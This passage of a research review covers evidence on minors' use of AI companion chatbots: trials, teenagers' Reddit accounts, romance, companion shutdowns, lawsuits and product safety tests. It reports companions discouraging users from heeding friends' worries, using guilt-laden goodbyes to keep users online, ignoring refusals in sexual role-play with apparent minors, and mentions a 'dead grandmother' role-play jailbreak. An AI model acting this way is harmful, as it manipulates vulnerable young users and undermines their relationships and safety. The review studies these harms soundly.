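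Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found that using a companion chatbot for 21 days had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. People who wanted more social connection saw the chatbot as more human, but lonelier people did not. This complicates the theory that people see chatbots as human because they need contact, since loneliness and wanting company don't always occur together. Those who saw the chatbot as more human also reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. This last finding is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to see the chatbot that way.

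### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The distinction between assignment and correlation is also essential for interpreting a much-cited trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults, with an average age of 40, to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice.

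In a March 2025 version of the paper, people who used voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. But the researchers had adjusted for how long each person used the chatbot, which itself depended on the type of chatbot. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day and users of the engaging voice averaged 6.2. Comparing people who chatted for six minutes a day therefore means comparing unusually keen text users with typical voice users, which brings back some of the differences that random assignment was meant to remove. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, which appears to be a later version, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

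The more widely repeated result is that people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less with other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The researchers didn't assign people to longer conversations, so this result doesn't show that longer use caused the loneliness. For example, a woman who quarrels with her sister in the second week may feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT for longer because of the quarrel.

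The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT was better or worse than none. Participants also used it for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, which left very little chance for displacement to appear. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, less than a quarter of the two hours that the average Character.AI user reportedly spends.

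### Four weeks with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made five versions of an existing language model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They did this by strengthening or weakening a pattern in the model's internal activity that makes it act like someone seeking a relationship, with jokes, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to talk with one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

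The table shows how much higher people rated the relationship-seeking versions than the relationship-avoiding ones, averaged over the month, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | 10.3 |
| How engaging it was | 7.4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 |
| How likeable it was | 5.4 |
| Reliance on it | 2.7 |
| Comfort in disclosing personal information | 2.5 |
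| How helpful it was | 0.2 (not significant) |

The helpfulness result is more informative than the one from Kim and colleagues because its margin of error was only about two points either way. It shows that the styles were close in helpfulness for adults.

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. Over time, people also felt less understood and sadder at the end of conversations, with the increase in sadness especially marked for the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern psychologists also see in addiction, where people keep seeking something they enjoy less and less. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

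The comparison with addiction seems premature. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people can be sorry to see something end without craving it. Sadness at an ending is also only one of the four markers of attachment. Reliance is closer to another marker, treating the chatbot as a safe haven, because it included wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions. The chatbot's warmth had a small effect on reliance, and the topic of conversation had a larger one. People assigned to talk about emotional and personal matters relied on the chatbot 8.6 points more than people assigned to talk about politics. A child who brings her troubles to a fairly plain AI assistant every evening may therefore come to rely on it more than one who swaps jokes with a very affectionate companion.

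Users liked moderately warm, relationship-seeking versions of the AI most and became most attached to them. The typical model released in 2025 was already slightly on the warm side of the scale.

People may also carry their expectations from one chatbot to another. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, gave 110 people who already had an AI companion a new, generic chatbot. By the third week, participants saw the new chatbot much as they saw their own companion. This is slight evidence against attachment, which is a bond with a particular figure, though people may see two chatbots as alike and still be unwilling to swap them.

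### How short-term comfort and long-term displacement can both be true

A girl at a new school could feel better after every conversation with a chatbot and still end the year with fewer friends, so studies of comfort and displacement need different comparisons. To test whether the chatbot comforts her, a researcher would compare how she feels after half an hour with it and after half an hour of videos. Testing whether it displaces her friendships would require comparing her life in June with the life she would have had in June without it.

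The comfort might contribute to the displacement. People look for company partly because loneliness is unpleasant. If a chatbot eases the girl's loneliness each evening, she may have less reason to risk sitting down at a table of strangers the next day. For a different child, the same relief might make that risk bearable. Fu and Zhao (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Connectedness*, propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that AI may protect adolescents in the short term and put them at risk in the long term.

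In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) surveyed 467 adults who used AI socially. People with closer bonds to an AI felt much more cared for and connected in that relationship, but closeness was only weakly linked to how lonely they were in general. This gives some support to the idea that people can feel comforted by an AI and still be lonely. The researchers surveyed people only once, so the results can't show how a bond affects loneliness over time.

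Randomized experiments have found that AI companions comfort users in the short term, at least when those users are adults. The evidence that companions displace human relationships over the long term is weaker because it is correlational, and some of the correlations can be explained just as well by people using companions to compensate for a lack of human contact.

### Which results carry over to minors

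The immediate appeal of a warm chatbot probably carries over from adults to children, since the 11- to 15-year-olds who read Kim and colleagues' two conversations also felt closer to the relational one. Short-term comfort seems likely to carry over too, because it depends mostly on feeling heard, which matters at least as much to teenagers as to adults. It is harder to guess whether the appeal would fade over four weeks, as it did for Kirk's adults. A 12-year-old might tire of a chatbot's warmth faster than a 40-year-old, or more slowly because they have fewer past relationships to compare it with.

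The absence of effects on adults' social lives is a poor guide to effects on children's. Nearly half of Fang's participants worked full-time, and more than half were married or in a relationship. An adult who lives with a partner and works in an office will see people regardless of five minutes spent with a chatbot. A 13-year-old's friendships are newer and change more from term to term, so a few months of staying in could harm her social life more.

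Adult studies also can't test the argument about social friction, because they measure mood, loneliness and time with others, and their participants have already learned social skills such as apologising. If a chatbot slows that learning in a child, the effect would show up in how she handles a quarrel at 16, and she might report feeling happy until then.

Some differences between minors and adults may make minors less vulnerable. School puts most children among dozens of peers for hours on school days, whether or not they want company, which limits how much human contact a chatbot can replace. An adult who lives alone and works from home has no such limit. A child's chatbot use might therefore matter more at weekends and in the summer holidays, when seeing a friend takes some effort, and for children who are out of school.

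## Teenagers' own accounts, romance and the loss of a companion

Most studies that follow companion users over time are of adults, so the fullest descriptions of how teenagers come to depend on a chatbot are teenagers' own. Many are on Reddit, where people post under pseudonyms in forums about particular subjects. The posts include details that a questionnaire would probably miss, such as guilt about neglecting a fictional character.

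### 318 posts about relying on Character.AI

For *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) at Drexel University in Philadelphia searched Character.AI's Reddit forum for words such as "addict", "attach", "rely" and "quit". This is the analysis of 318 posts that Neuroscience News described. The posts date from January 2023 to April 2025. The researchers used a language model to pick out posts that seemed to be by 13- to 17-year-olds, then checked its choices by hand. They paraphrased every post they published, because anyone could use a search engine to find the writer from an exact quotation.

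Teenagers who explained why they had started mostly gave emotional reasons. In 39 posts they wanted to cope with stress or distress, in 24 they were lonely, and in 13 they wanted help with their mental health. Only 10 posts mentioned creative writing or role-play, and 8 mentioned boredom. One teenager had made a bot to act as a father, and another began after a break-up. But at most 94 posts gave any of these five reasons, less than a third of the total. The search words also included "escaping", which would have turned up more posts by unhappy teenagers than by bored ones.

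Some posts describe use that grew slowly. One teenager used the app occasionally at first, then every day "once I started to sink into depression". Another was shocked to have spent 89 hours on a screen in one week, or nearly 13 hours a day. In the first account, the depression came before the heavy use, as Huang and colleagues also found in their panel of Chinese adolescents.

The researchers compared the posts with the six components of a widely used model of behavioural addiction by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. The table shows the most common sign of each.

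| Component | What it means | Most common sign in the posts | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The habit clashes with the rest of life, or with the person's own wishes | Frustration at being unable to stop | 60 |
| Salience | The habit dominates thoughts and feelings | Feeling attached to bots | 43 |
| Withdrawal | Stopping causes distress | Being upset by changes to the app | 22 |
| Relapse | The person quits and then returns | Going back after a period away | 15 |
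| Tolerance | The person needs more to get the same effect | Casual use that became serious | 13 |
| Mood modification | The person uses the habit to change how they feel | Using bots to feel better | 13 |

Conflict took many forms, such as one teenager skipping classes to use the app and another giving up drawing and writing fan fiction. In 40 posts, teenagers said they put Character.AI ahead of everything else, including schoolwork and looking after themselves. In an example of salience, one teenager had thought of a character as a girlfriend for months and thought about her all day. Relapse often followed a low mood, with teenagers reinstalling the deleted app for comfort.

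Some of the components fit the posts better than others. A teenager annoyed by a new filter isn't necessarily in withdrawal, and only five posts described still thinking about the bots after quitting. Growing use isn't necessarily tolerance, since people also spend longer on a story when it gets good. Mood modification looks rare mainly because the researchers counted the 39 posts about coping as reasons for starting. The evidence for the six components comes from different people, as does De Freitas's evidence for the four markers of attachment, so the counts don't show that any one teenager had all six.

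The posts are stronger evidence of over-reliance than of addiction, because over-reliance requires only loss of control or harm. A teenager who has repeatedly tried to stop, sleeps badly and is failing at school has a problem, whether or not psychologists should call it an addiction.

Teenagers also wrote about cutting down or quitting. In 40 posts they said they had realised the app was harming them, and in 36 they asked other users how to quit. In 18, they had lost interest after making friends, starting a relationship or getting busy with something else. Those 18 posts fit compensation, because the chatbot mattered less once the teenager had company. But 24 posts described neglected or damaged relationships, which fits displacement, so both evidently happen, sometimes perhaps to the same teenager.

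### Why the posts can't show how common this is

The researchers searched for posts about dependence, so their sample can't show how common dependence is. Teenagers who chat with a companion for only a few minutes have little reason to post about it. Sixty of the 318 posts expressed frustration at being unable to stop, but that doesn't mean 19% of teenage users feel that way. The posts also can't establish a cause. A girl who blames the app for her falling grades may be right, but neither she nor the researchers know what her grades would have been without it.

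*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) is a larger study with the same limitation. It analysed 3,930 posts from a search of 260 forums. The researchers again filtered for words about attachment and overuse, and they told a language model to prioritise passages about dependence and distress. The model also inferred the posters' ages from clues such as mentions of teachers and exams. Some of the posts are about Replika, which officially admits only adults, so those posters were either teenagers breaking the rules or adults the model had misclassified.

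The larger study is more useful because it covers a wider range of experiences. The biggest group, 1,730 posts, described the harms of dependence, including shame, lost time and neglected schoolwork. One student did well in several hard classes but took no pleasure in it, having spent the lessons thinking about the chatbot. Grades alone would not have shown this harm. Almost as many posts (1,553) described the chatbot as an always-available source of comfort or company. One user tried different pronouns with it, which felt less awkward than trying them with a person. Another practised romantic conversations and then felt confident enough to talk to a crush.

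Some posts closely match De Freitas's idea of caregiving capture. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, "even though I knew it was not real". This shows that such guilt can occur even when the user knows the chatbot isn't real, but a single post by someone who was probably a teenager doesn't test De Freitas's theory.

Parents notice different things from teenagers, according to *What Parents Can See* (2026), which compares posts in forums for each group. Teenagers wrote about over-reliance, for example in a friend who let Character.AI make everyday decisions, but also about good advice. One realised while talking to a chatbot that something they had thought of as bullying was sexual assault. The parents' posts included more extreme cases, such as a chatbot that helped a child hide an eating disorder. Parents who discover such a conversation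 have a strong reason to post about it, but few would hear about an ordinary chat, good or bad.

### How role-play becomes a romance

A 14-year-old who writes a fantasy story with a bot may start a relationship with one of the characters without deciding to. Suppose the knight in her story asks one evening how her day went, and she tells him about her maths test instead of continuing the story. The next day he asks about her result. If this goes on, the story may become mostly an excuse to talk to him.

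The most detailed study of how such romances develop includes no minors. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people aged 18 to 26 who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Twelve of them also annotated screenshots of important moments. Six had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok.

Most of the romances began during a difficult time, such as a lonely year at university, a break-up, a fight with a parent or a run of exams. Others began with curiosity or a video on TikTok. The romances deepened through routine. One man texted his companion each morning about breakfast and college, and it told him to take care and wear sunscreen. A woman who started with about two hours of conversation was soon chatting from when she woke until she fell asleep. Thirteen of the 16 people had conflicts with their companions, often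 because the companion forgot things or an update changed it. Seven broke up with their companions, but five went back.

Participants also thought they had gained from the relationship. One woman, who had texted her companion every night while revising for exams, called it "a trial run". She arrived at college more confident and made friends she might otherwise have been too awkward to approach. Another learned to say when she was upset instead of exploding later. Both cases fit the stimulation hypothesis, though people starting college have many other reasons to make friends.

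Participants sometimes found it hard to separate the harms from the benefits. One man felt so much less anxious that he stopped his medication and therapy, which he considered a success. A woman who credited her companion with making her more patient also found it harder to comfort other people, because she had got used to receiving comfort without giving any. Neugnot-Cerioli's argument about social friction predicts this kind of loss. Four of the 16 participants wondered or believed that they might one day share a reality with their companion, in some cases after death.

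Romantic bonds occur among minors too. Surveys have found romantic or flirtatious use among around 6% to 8% of teenagers, and in 22 of the 318 Drexel posts, teenagers treated a bot as a real companion or partner. Some started for the same reasons as Chen and Hiniker's participants, including loneliness and break-ups. Nobody appears to have followed minors' romances over time, so we can only guess whether they deepen, end and resume in the same way.

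Inexperience might make the effects on minors stronger. Several of Chen and Hiniker's participants could compare the AI with a former boyfriend or girlfriend, but one 20-year-old had never had a crush. She said her companion taught her what love is, and that the point of loving someone is wanting to be good to them. She also thought she could now accept a loveless marriage arranged by her family, because she had already experienced an ideal relationship. A 13-year-old is much more likely to have no past relationship to compare with the AI than to have one.

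### Consent and expectations of partners

In 801 of the posts that Namvarpour, Chang and Razi analysed, users described chatbots taking on romantic, sexual or stereotyped roles, often against the user's wishes. One user had set up a character as a parent, but it kept turning the relationship sexual. Another told the bot that they were underage, but it continued. When a third told it to stop, it replied that it would carry on. Some users had to edit the bot's messages to end the scene.

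Adults may also find this upsetting, but a teenager may have no experience of intimacy to compare it with. The researchers worry that teenagers will learn from a bot that ignores a refusal that consent is negotiable. This fear is reasonable, though nobody has shown that such bots change how teenagers treat each other or what they put up with. Even without that evidence, the exposure is harmful enough to object to. Some bots also ignored the identity a user had chosen, for example by having a man make advances to a female character who was interested only in women. This could matter more for sexually diverse teenagers, who were more likely to use companions in the Australian survey.

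Some users object to filters. *Technically Love* (2026) analysed Reddit discussions of AI romance among people of unknown age. About a fifth of posts described unwanted or worrying behaviour by bots, but other users complained that companies had blocked sexual or intense role-play they wanted. Some of the teenagers in the Drexel study complained more narrowly that the filters blocked even hugs. A filter that blocks hugs along with sexual advances will frustrate a teenager who only wants comforting.

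The psychologist Thao Ha and her colleagues at Arizona State University worry that teenagers will expect human partners to behave like chatbots. They call this "maladaptive relational learning", according to ASU News. A boy who is used to instant replies and constant agreement might take his girlfriend's silence or disagreement as a sign that she doesn't care. Two of Ha's co-authors were high-school students aged 16 and 17. One of them, Susana Ortega, said that AI is "programmed to like you" and that people who are always satisfied don't learn from obstacles. Other students described turning to a chatbot for validation after an argument with a partner. They also saw benefits, such as that AI costs less than a therapist.

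These views come from conversations with a group of students, which didn't measure how chatbots affect expectations. Among Chen and Hiniker's young adults, the effects were mixed. One man wished for a partner who was "a little more obedient", and another compared people unfavourably with Grok, which he called "the perfect model". But a woman whose ex-boyfriend had never listened to her decided to look for someone who would, and another resolved to avoid possessive men after dating a possessive character. Higher expectations can be an improvement, depending on what the person was willing to accept before. Ha is recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study using data from their phones, which should provide better evidence about minors.

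### When a companion changes or disappears

Unlike a human partner, an AI companion can change for all its users at once because of a software update. In February 2023, Replika's company removed erotic role-play without warning, and some users, officially all adults, mourned their old companions. Their mental health also appeared to worsen, although they could still talk to the companion. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the Replika research alongside a study of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Many of the Soulmate users described the shutdown as a death, and some tried to rebuild their companion on another app.

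There is a little evidence about younger children from the shutdown of Moxie, a talking robot for children aged 5 to 10, including neurodivergent children. Its maker closed after a funding round collapsed. Research on the shutdown, which Do and colleagues also review, documented children's distress and the burden on their families, as parents had to explain why a robot that seemed to care would stop working.

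Teenagers in the Drexel study reacted to losing characters in similar terms. One asked whether it was healthy to cry about a favourite bot being down. Another couldn't sleep for fear that "my lover might be gone by morning". A third had tried similar apps but missed one particular character. That post suggests a tie to one individual, which Ainsworth's definition of attachment requires. The adults in Hwang and colleagues' study seemed less particular about which companion they had, but they hadn't lost their own.

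To find out whether these reactions are more than scattered anecdotes, Do and colleagues listed 30 occasions on which a company changed or withdrew a companion. For 19 of these, they analysed about 7 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They compared the companion forums with forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, in case anxiety was rising across Reddit for other reasons. They used software to estimate what share of posts expressed anxiety, loneliness and other kinds of distress.

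After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed stress rose by about 6%. The estimated rise for suicidal thoughts was 11.5%, with a plausible range from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. These are small changes for a forum as a whole. If 20 in every 1,000 posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, an 11.5% rise in the odds would mean about 22 in every 1,000 afterwards.

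The kind of change mattered more. When a change removed or severely restricted something users relied on to keep the relationship going, the odds of suicidal expression were about 1.5 times those after milder disruptions, and the odds of loneliness were about 1.4 times as high. Loneliness also rose more when companies offered no practical help, such as a way to save old conversations. This suggests that how a company withdraws a companion affects how much it hurts users, although the estimates rest on only 19 events.

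Part of the increase may come from a change in who posts. Heartbroken users come to a forum after a shutdown, while those who don't mind have little reason to post, so the share of distressed posts can rise even if nobody who was already posting feels worse. The analysis also found no clear sign that disruptions affecting children or other vulnerable users led to more distress. This should reassure parents only a little, because few of the events involved such users and the forums mix minors with adults.

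### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

The largest withdrawal aimed at teenagers came in late 2025. In October, under legal and regulatory pressure, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It first limited these chats to two hours a day, then ended them about a month after the announcement. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the app, gives the end date as 25 November.

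No published study appears to have measured the same teenagers before and after the ban. The Drexel researchers had collected their posts by April 2025, so for reactions to the ban they can only cite news coverage in which teenagers described confusion and distress. Do and colleagues cite research on several companion communities in which some users found losing access highly distressing. This evidence shows that some people suffered, but not how many, for how long, or whether they later slept better and saw more of their friends.

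The posts in the larger Reddit study suggest why some minors objected. One wrote that the app had helped them manage their mental health and that they had lost the app because of their age. Others accepted the need for protection but wanted the company to block sexual content and leave comfort and creative writing alone. Among the earlier Drexel posts, 17 instead described giving up the app because filters had made it dull. Teenagers who use the app out of habit may be relieved to lose it, but those who use it to get through bad nights may need something to replace it.

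It is also unclear how many minors the ban stopped. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* notes that a young person could easily sign up with a false age. According to Axios' *AI companions*, Character.AI moves anyone it suspects of being under 18 to a restricted version until they verify their age through an outside company. Some users in the larger Reddit study gave up an app rather than let it check their face, because they feared being hacked or identified.

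Those who kept their companions may lose them anyway. On 12 October 2026, the company announced that it had filed for bankruptcy protection and was seeking a buyer under court supervision. It will wind the platform down if no suitable offer appears, according to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

### What the lawsuits show about attachment

The best-known account of a teenager's bond with a chatbot comes from a lawsuit. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. She said he had spent months in an emotional and sexual relationship with a chatbot and that she learned of it only after his death, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide linked to Character.AI*. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental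 health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that she alleged the relationship made him withdraw from his family and that Character.AI failed to respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm.

These are allegations, and no court has decided whether they are true. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed to the stage where each side must hand over evidence. She also declined to hold, at that point, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, on terms that are not public. Garcia's case formally ended on 15 October 2026, and she cannot bring the same claims again. These dates come from court records, as reported in *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a list of cases published by an app maker.

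Three other family suits against Character.AI ended the same way that month. As of 25 October 2026, according to Moen, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or injury. Florida and at least six other states have since sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law, but no court had ruled on those suits by that date.

If Garcia's description is accurate, her son had formed an intense romantic bond with a chatbot and was spending less time with the people around him. That would be serious evidence that such a bond can form at 14. It wouldn't show that the bond caused his death, or even made him withdraw. Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit* reports that his parents had hired a therapist for his mental health. A boy who is already unwell may turn to a chatbot because he is withdrawing, and the chatbot may then make it easier to withdraw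 further.

A trial might have clarified the order of events, because lawyers could have compared his conversations with the chatbot to what his family, teachers and therapist remembered. The conversations alone could show how often he wrote and what he said, but not whom he had tried to talk to first.

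## Product tests and the advice to keep under-18s away

Outsiders rarely see what a chatbot has told a teenager unless the family shares the conversation or a court makes the company produce it. A tester can create a similar record in an afternoon by opening an account as a 14-year-old and typing what a teenager that age might type. Researchers call this a third-party risk assessment when an organization independent of the maker does it to test a product's dangers. The best-known one led Common Sense Media to advise that nobody under 18 should use an AI companion.

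### How Common Sense Media tested companions

Common Sense Media tested Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companions with help from Brainstorm, a mental health innovation lab at Stanford's medical school. The organisation announced the results in *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) on 30 April 2025. Its report on Character.AI, *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), describes the tests in most detail. Testers opened accounts modelled on users of several ages, including 14, 17 and 21, and talked to companions by text and by voice. Character.AI was the only platform they tested that admitted teenagers, and it relied on users to state their own age.

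The testers took their list of harms from *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), a study of harmful behaviour in Replika conversations. Besides obvious dangers such as encouraging self-harm, the list includes "relational transgressions", meaning control, manipulation, infidelity and disregard for the user's feelings. In one example from the study, Replika acts jealous when users talk about the people in their lives.

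Common Sense Media then rated each product on eight principles. Character.AI got the worst rating, "unacceptable", for keeping children safe, being effective and supporting human connection. It got "high risk" on four other principles and "moderate" on the last. The overall rating depends on how bad each harm would be and how likely it is, rather than on an average of the eight ratings. The likelihood scale has five steps: "unlikely", "infrequent", "occasional", "probable" and "expected". The table, based on Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, shows how likely a harm must be to result in one of the two worst ratings.

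| How bad the harm would be | Becomes "high risk" once it is | Becomes "unacceptable" once it is |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible or limited | Never | Never |
| Considerable | Probable | Never |
| Significant | Infrequent | Probable |
| Severe | Unlikely | Infrequent |

The bottom row matters most for companions. A severe harm makes a product unacceptable unless the harm is unlikely, so testers need to know only whether it is more than "unlikely", not whether it turns up in 1% of conversations or 20%. The method sets no percentages for its likelihood terms, so researchers and expert advisers use their judgement.

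### What the companions told the testers

Every test account on Character.AI had several conversations in which a companion claimed to be real, to have feelings or to do things that humans do. The companions also said many times that they weren't human. A disclaimer at the bottom of each chat told users to treat everything as fiction, but the testers stopped noticing it.

Some replies went well beyond claiming to be real. When a tester posing as a 14-year-old asked a companion whether it ever dreamed about them, it said it often did, and it later agreed that the two might be soulmates. Another companion questioned whether a tester posing as a 17-year-old really cared about it. De Freitas expects this kind of appeal to make users feel responsible for a chatbot, but an adult tester can't show whether a real 17-year-old would feel that way.

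Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* reports that when testers said their friends were worried about how much they used the app, the companions discouraged them from listening. This may be the most worrying finding about attachment, because a worried friend is one of the few people likely to notice over-reliance early. A teenager who sides with the chatbot loses that warning and perhaps the friend. A companion's false claim to be real may have little effect by comparison, since most children already know it isn't a person.

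The tests also covered children turning to a companion for safety. One tester described a father who shouted insults and locked the user in a bedroom, then asked for help. The companion threatened to take "extreme measures" against him. A frightened child might find that comforting, but it wouldn't get her out of the house or connect her with anyone who could, and acting on the threat could put her in more danger.

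Other failures had less to do with attachment. Companions encouraged a "14-year-old" to drop out of school and took part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to teenagers. Character.AI blocked much of this in text, but the blocks seemed to disappear for some testers in voice mode. Common Sense Media concluded that companions pose unacceptable risks to everyone under 18. It also called for age checks that don't rely on users' honesty, and for scrutiny of how companions encourage emotional dependency.

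The same report accepts that a companion can be a safe place to raise things a teenager isn't ready to discuss with anyone, and that some companions gave good advice about friendship and peer pressure. It argues that teenagers can't get these benefits without the risks, because a companion that helps with a quarrel will also discuss any other subject the user raises.

The report treats outside research less evenly. It dismisses a study in which companions eased loneliness because it lasted only a week, which is a fair criticism. But it then cites the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI as a sign of what longer use does, which that trial can't show. It also presents allegations from lawsuits as established facts, including the claim that a companion encouraged a 14-year-old to take his own life. The transcripts are much stronger evidence than this summary of the research.

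### How the ratings of assistants changed

At first, Common Sense Media considered AI assistants much safer than companions. In August 2024 it rated Claude, Anthropic's assistant, "minimal risk" (Axios, *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens*, 2024). When the companion results came out, *Why AI 'Companions' Are Not Kids' Friends* (Steyer, 2025) distinguished companions from tools like ChatGPT and Claude because companions prioritise acting like a friend. The organisation's later ratings make this distinction seem less important.

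| Product | When rated | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | August 2024 | Minimal |
| AI companions | April 2025 | Unacceptable |
| ChatGPT | October 2025 | High |
| ChatGPT for mental health support | November 2025 | Unacceptable |
| Claude | By mid-2026 | Moderate |
| AI answers in Google Search | July 2026 | Unacceptable |
| ChatGPT for Teens | October 2026 | Unacceptable |

Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* also lists AI toys as unacceptable, along with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI that includes companions.

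A product could get a worse rating from Common Sense Media in 2026 than in 2024 without having become more dangerous, because the test was harder. By 2026 the organisation had added "red lines", a set of severe harms with demanding pass marks, such as spotting at least 95% of clear statements that a child is in crisis. An older version of its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* had no red lines.

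The assessment of ChatGPT for Teens is the most useful for comparing companions with assistants. OpenAI launched this version of ChatGPT on 18 August 2026 for users it knows or suspects are 13 to 17, and said the chatbot should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes more than 4,000 test prompts, about half sent before the launch and half after. They included 168 on relationships and growing up, which testers sent from accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old.

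The answers to those 168 prompts hardly changed. ChatGPT still named a favourite colour. It refused romantic role-play when a tester asked for it outright, but it answered "Are you cheating on me?" in the role of a partner. When a tester described danger from another person, such as an aggressive brother, ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult. It rarely did so when the possible problem was the user's relationship with ChatGPT.

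When a user told ChatGPT that "my other friends tell me I talk to you too much", it agreed that the friends had a point, then added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." The AI companions had discouraged users from heeding the same warning. Both kinds of product received the same rating, so a parent who reads only the rating can't tell that they failed in different ways.

ChatGPT's rating is due in large part to how it handled crises. Three psychiatrists picked out 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after, while the share that suggested talking to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The psychiatrists and other clinicians who reviewed the answers often thought the advice itself was good.

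OpenAI disputes the results, mainly those on alerts to parents, which failed to arrive in a dedicated test of more than a dozen accounts. The company told NPR (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026) that the testers hadn't waited the several hours it takes to activate the link between a parent's account and a child's. Common Sense Media replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than that. The delay may well explain some of the missing alerts, but it doesn't explain the friend-like replies, which don't depend on a parent's account.

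The assessment may even have understated how warm ChatGPT can be, because the testers did not change the settings that make it friendlier and more enthusiastic. Teenagers can change these settings, according to Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*.

### Tests of goodbyes and of crises

The companion tests show that a chatbot can act possessively. To find out how often it does, researchers need to run many ordinary conversations and count such replies. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), the farewell audit that De Freitas cites, did this for six apps. The researchers exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot, then sent a plain goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies per app, 1,200 in all, and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. These included implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot,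 pressing the user with questions, and ignoring the goodbye.

With 200 replies, the margin of error for any one app is at most

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 percentage points, assuming that the replies are independent of one another. That is precise enough to tell an app that often does this from one that hardly ever does. Nobody had to coax the chatbots either, since every user eventually says goodbye. The audit's weakness is that four exchanges make a very short relationship. A companion with months of stored conversations might respond differently, and so might the user.

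Software can also play the user. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), researchers set Replika to act as a girlfriend or boyfriend and had simulated users hold 40 conversations with it, before putting them through riskier scenarios. The emotion Replika expressed most often was curiosity, followed by caring, and the researchers think the curiosity keeps users talking. It may, but good friends ask questions too, and counting emotions can't show whether the curiosity helps a lonely user or just keeps her online.

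Several teams have tested what chatbots do when a teenager is in trouble. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, published in JAMA Network Open, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) examined consumer chatbots' content policies and their responses to adolescent health crises. Examining both is useful because a company can have a sensible policy that its chatbot doesn't follow. In *When Compliance Is Not Safety*, Zavaleta-Monestel, Arguedas-Chacón and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a company can meet every legal requirement for disclosure and paperwork while its chatbot still recognises suicide risk unreliably.

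Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, gave ten therapy and companion bots three fictional cases of distressed teenagers who proposed something harmful or unwise. The study tested whether the bots would oppose these proposals, which matters when a child has come to trust a bot, because one that never disagrees can't protect her from her own bad ideas.

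The results of such tests depend on how the simulated teenager talks. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that most chatbots in youth-specific tests offered crisis resources, and that chatbots have become much better at responding to direct statements about suicide. But it also describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which a chatbot gave harmful answers to a fictional 13-year-old 44% of the time. Both findings can be true because teenagers often hint at what is wrong or bring it up gradually, and a chatbot that responds well to direct statements can still miss hints.

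### What a tester can establish

Testers who push a product show what it can do, but not how often children encounter that behavior, because the testers chose the messages. Few teenagers would think of some of the prompts Common Sense Media used. To get instructions for making napalm, a tester asked a companion to play a dead grandmother who used to describe the process at bedtime. Almost every companion produced verbal abuse, but testers had sought it by asking for brutal honesty with swearing.

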